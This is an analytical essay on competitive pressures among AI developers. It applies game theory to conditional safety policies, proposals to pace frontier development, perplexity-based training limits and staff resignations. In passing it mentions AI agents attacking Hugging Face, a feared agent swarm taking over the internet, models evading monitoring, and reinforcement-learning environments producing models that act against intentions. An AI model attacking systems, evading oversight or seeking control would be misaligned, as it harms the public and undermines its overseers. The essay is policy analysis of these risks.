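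Despite its name, this is mainly an incentive rather than a frame, because it changes the payoff for carelessness. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose recruits and customers worth 3 points move from the careless company to the careful one. The careless company then gets 2 and the careful one 3, so caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. If they are worth only 1.5 points, the careless company gets 3.5 and the careful one 1.5. Each company then does best by doing the opposite of its rival, and the industry ends up with one careful company that treats safety as its niche.

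Amodei's evidence that the reward is large comes from his own recruiting, and he gives no figures. The mechanism is most plausible for practices that outsiders can see and that take little time. He admits that the race to the top works best for the company in front, because it can push the others harder to improve, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. A company that believes this theory has a safety reason to want to win as well as a commercial one.

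Executives sound blunter when they write to staff. In February 2025 The New York Times obtained a memo in which Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the people building its Gemini models that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it, and recommended a 60-hour week. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Newspapers are more likely to print memos like these than routine ones about testing procedures, so leaks exaggerate how often executives talk this way.

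Deutsch's players cooperated much less when he told them to win, even though the instruction didn't change their payoffs. Employees with shares in an AI company already gain financially when it does well, so a memo about winning reminds them of an existing incentive. The effect of the wording is therefore harder to isolate than in the laboratory, and probably smaller.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

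Companies also compete over how many precautions to take, and their policies include conditions that depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which determines the safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

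Anthropic had put a similar clause into its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would also publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its pledge not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. According to TIME, the new policy promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

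These are the policies of conditional cooperators, who hold back if they expect others to. There is a good argument for writing the condition down, because rivals have less to gain from carelessness if they know the company will match it. A company that would keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did would be easier to exploit.

The weakness appears when several companies adopt the same condition. Suppose each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its safeguards for a year, leaving aside any reaction to its rivals. There is a 59 per cent chance that all five do so, and a 41 per cent chance that at least one lapses, which permits the others to follow. The condition is least harmful if companies are reluctant to use it, but each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable". Kelley and Stahelski found that competitive people expect others to be competitive,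 which suggests that the companies keenest to win would be the quickest to conclude that a rival had let its safeguards lapse.

Anthropic's 2024 reasoning also assumes that one reckless developer creates nearly all the risk, so a second developer that lowers its safeguards adds little. The RAND model of the AI race makes the same assumption. If each careless developer instead adds its own chance of a stolen model or an escaped agent, the reasoning fails, and a developer should respond to a rival's lapse by keeping its own safeguards and complaining loudly.

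OpenAI's clause provides only for lowering safeguards in response to a rival, while Anthropic's promise to match competitors' efforts would raise its own, but only as far as those competitors' efforts go.

### From impossible to necessary

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly.

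Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) since about the summer, and progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, agents running on OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, and he urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it. He called earlier proposals for a pause, such as the 2023 open letter, premature because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time about how powerful ones go wrong.

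The plan has three parts, and they differ in how far they depend on other people:

| Step | Who has to act | What Amodei says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Each company | Anthropic will do it whatever others do |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries together | Some forms are legally difficult and need government support |
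| International coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Possible only as far as compliance can be verified |

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, so executives who privately negotiated a joint slowdown could face prosecution for cooperation that the public might want.

Evaluators come first because they make it possible to check the other steps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on visibility, and an outsider who works inside each company and reports on its training runs would provide some of it. Puel calls this the first time an AI company has committed to unilateral measures without coordination, and adds that the measures are modest.

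Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. Karpf was less impressed. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself at all.

Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is close to ideal for the leader, since everyone slows down and the ranking stays the same. A company in second or third place gets the same extra safety but gives up the chance to overtake. If it cares mostly about relative gain, it will refuse, and a leader with the same priority will refuse any version that lets others catch up. An agreed slowdown therefore requires companies that value reducing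 risk more than their ranking.

The episode is relevant to whether race language blocks cooperation because Amodei was still using that language. In Part 2 he describes the field as a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. By his account, he had changed his estimate of the danger, which is one of the factors that can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in the RAND model. His account may leave out other pressures. Puel notes that the essay followed a week in which Anthropic employees had warned that AI's current path could lead to human extinction.

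### Six weeks, or three days

In Part 2, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley added that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

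He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of the delay on when dangerous capabilities arrive and got a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates it. The group also estimated what longer-lasting rules would do:

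| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps to build the next, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The same rule with a 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the forecasters who produced them think the world should slow down far more than Anthropic proposes.

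The six-week wait sets the work back just three days because it delays only the training run. Researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the January run will use them, which recovers most of the lost time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to the research itself and repeats with every model.

Amodei can still be right that the delay is costly, because a later model means later sales. That cost matters if the delay is a signal, because a sacrifice is better evidence of restraint than a promise, which rivals have reason to discount. But if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, a company determined to win could accept it too, so rivals should raise their estimate of Anthropic's restraint only a little. Rivals also cannot see when a training run begins unless the evaluators tell them.

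Lifland thinks the more important disagreement is over how much time safety needs. Amodei expects the right choices to make the risk very small and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland expects safety work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is close to the strategy of starting Safe and then copying the rival in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated race, although players there could see every move the rival made, which two governments cannot do.

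### Limits relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published one by Altman and Brockman. They proposed limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as confidence in safety grows and human abilities improve. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future to it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say so.

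OpenAI had already asked frontier companies to agree on shared safety principles in *AI progress and recommendations*. The new proposal differs by setting a limit for every model relative to the people who have to control it, whereas race framing compares companies' models with each other. A company can therefore fail to stay within the limit even if no rival has a better model.

A ceiling also affects companies' relative positions differently from a general slowdown. Suppose one company is three months ahead. If everyone halves their speed, it stays ahead. If everyone must stop at the same level, its rival catches up three months after it gets there. A trailing company should therefore like ceilings more than the leader does. Self-interest does not neatly explain who proposed what, though, because Amodei's principles for legislation would also let government block models whose abilities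 had outgrown their safeguards. If a company may pass the ceiling by proving its safeguards, the quickest way back into the lead is to do the safety work first, which makes this a race to the top with a safety requirement.

### How a measure of progress changes the contest

An agreed limit has to be stated as a number that all parties accept, and on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it always gives a probability of one half to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, is then about 0.69.

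Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models would have taken eleven months to cross that range at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

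He proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present method of monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. He conceded that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve. The exchange is a small example of conditional cooperation, in which one company gave something up first and its closest rival reciprocated within two weeks, though neither gave up any speed.

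The two companies' figures are hard to compare because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its average loss per token is 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the second model seems much nearer the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, and the AI Futures Project thinks a third party could easily build a shared test.

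*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), summarises three of Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

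His next objection is that companies could easily game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but could be brilliant at everything else. An auditor would spot that, but a milder version would be harder to catch. Suppose a model gives one token in a hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one half, and is otherwise unchanged. Its log-perplexity rises by about 0.13, equal to ten months of progress at the recent rate.

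Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

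Larsen and colleagues explain that this last possibility is dangerous because unused discoveries accumulate, and whoever breaks the limit or steals the discoveries can apply them all at once. In the earlier stag hunt, both players get 5 for cooperating and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose stored-up progress adds half a point a month to the lone defector's payoff. After two months, a player needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate, up from one half, and after four months no assurance is enough. Such a limit gets harder to keep the longer it lasts, unless it also restrains the research.

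Perplexity can serve as a win condition for AI companies. When a company publishes its perplexity as a sign of progress, it has reason to push the figure down, and rivals who see it have reason to push theirs lower, much as Messick and Thorngate's players competed over the second score once they could see it. If the same number becomes a limit, companies want the reported figure to stay high while their real ability grows elsewhere. Both uses of the measure change where companies direct their effort without making them want to compete less.

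Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that a limit that misses reinforcement learning is incomplete but would slow some progress and set a standard that companies could improve, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki did not say who would judge it. Kaplan wants to track several measures together, including a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make gaming them harder, but it would also make it harder for rivals to agree.

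### What employees say and do

An AI company depends on its staff, so they could in principle restrain it when its rivals cannot. The clearest statements come from people who have left. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in January 2025 that the industry was "stuck in a really bad equilibrium", in which even a company that wanted to be responsible would speed up because others could cut corners to catch up. His description fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt that has settled on the worse outcome. He blamed what the companies do and expect of each other, and he asked for regulation.

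The departures of 2026 were angrier. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

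People who resign in protest are a poor sample of their colleagues. Hubinger's case shows that alarm about the risk doesn't determine whether someone resigns. Other staff have tried to change things collectively. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public without retaliation, arguing that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. More recently, employees of frontier companies wrote an open letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) recommends in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to readers who ask what it means to pace the frontier.

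On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who care most about safety to leave the frontier companies. The case for leaving is strongest if insiders have little influence and their presence mainly makes a company look responsible. The case against it is that the people most likely to heed him work where concern about safety is most common, so the most careful companies would lose the most staff, and those who remained would be, on average, more comfortable with racing. Amodei's race to the top also depends on people choosing employers for their safety practices, and people who leave the frontier companies no longer contribute to it. If concerned staff left every company at once, the whole field would bear the loss, but that would require the sort of coordination that the companies themselves have not managed.

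Pinter and colleagues found that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals did. Events at Anthropic in September point the other way, since some employees were demanding caution just before its leader called for it. This may be because the groups want different things. Teams in an experiment have only their shared winnings at stake, whereas employees who take extinction seriously expect to share the losses.

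A 2023 survey suggests that support for restraint is broad when nobody has to give anything up for it. Schuett and colleagues asked experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. They did not have to say whether their own company should do these things if its rivals did not, and the companies' policies now depend on that question.

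The experiments on framing recruited students, bankers and members of the public, and none tested race framing on AI company staff. Staff did play in four of the *Intelligence Rising* sessions, but those games had no comparison group. A company could test the effect of race framing by giving its researchers the same proposal for a joint slowdown, but describing the other companies to half of them as competitors in a race and to the rest as developers facing the same risk. It could then ask each group how likely the other companies were to keep to the proposal.
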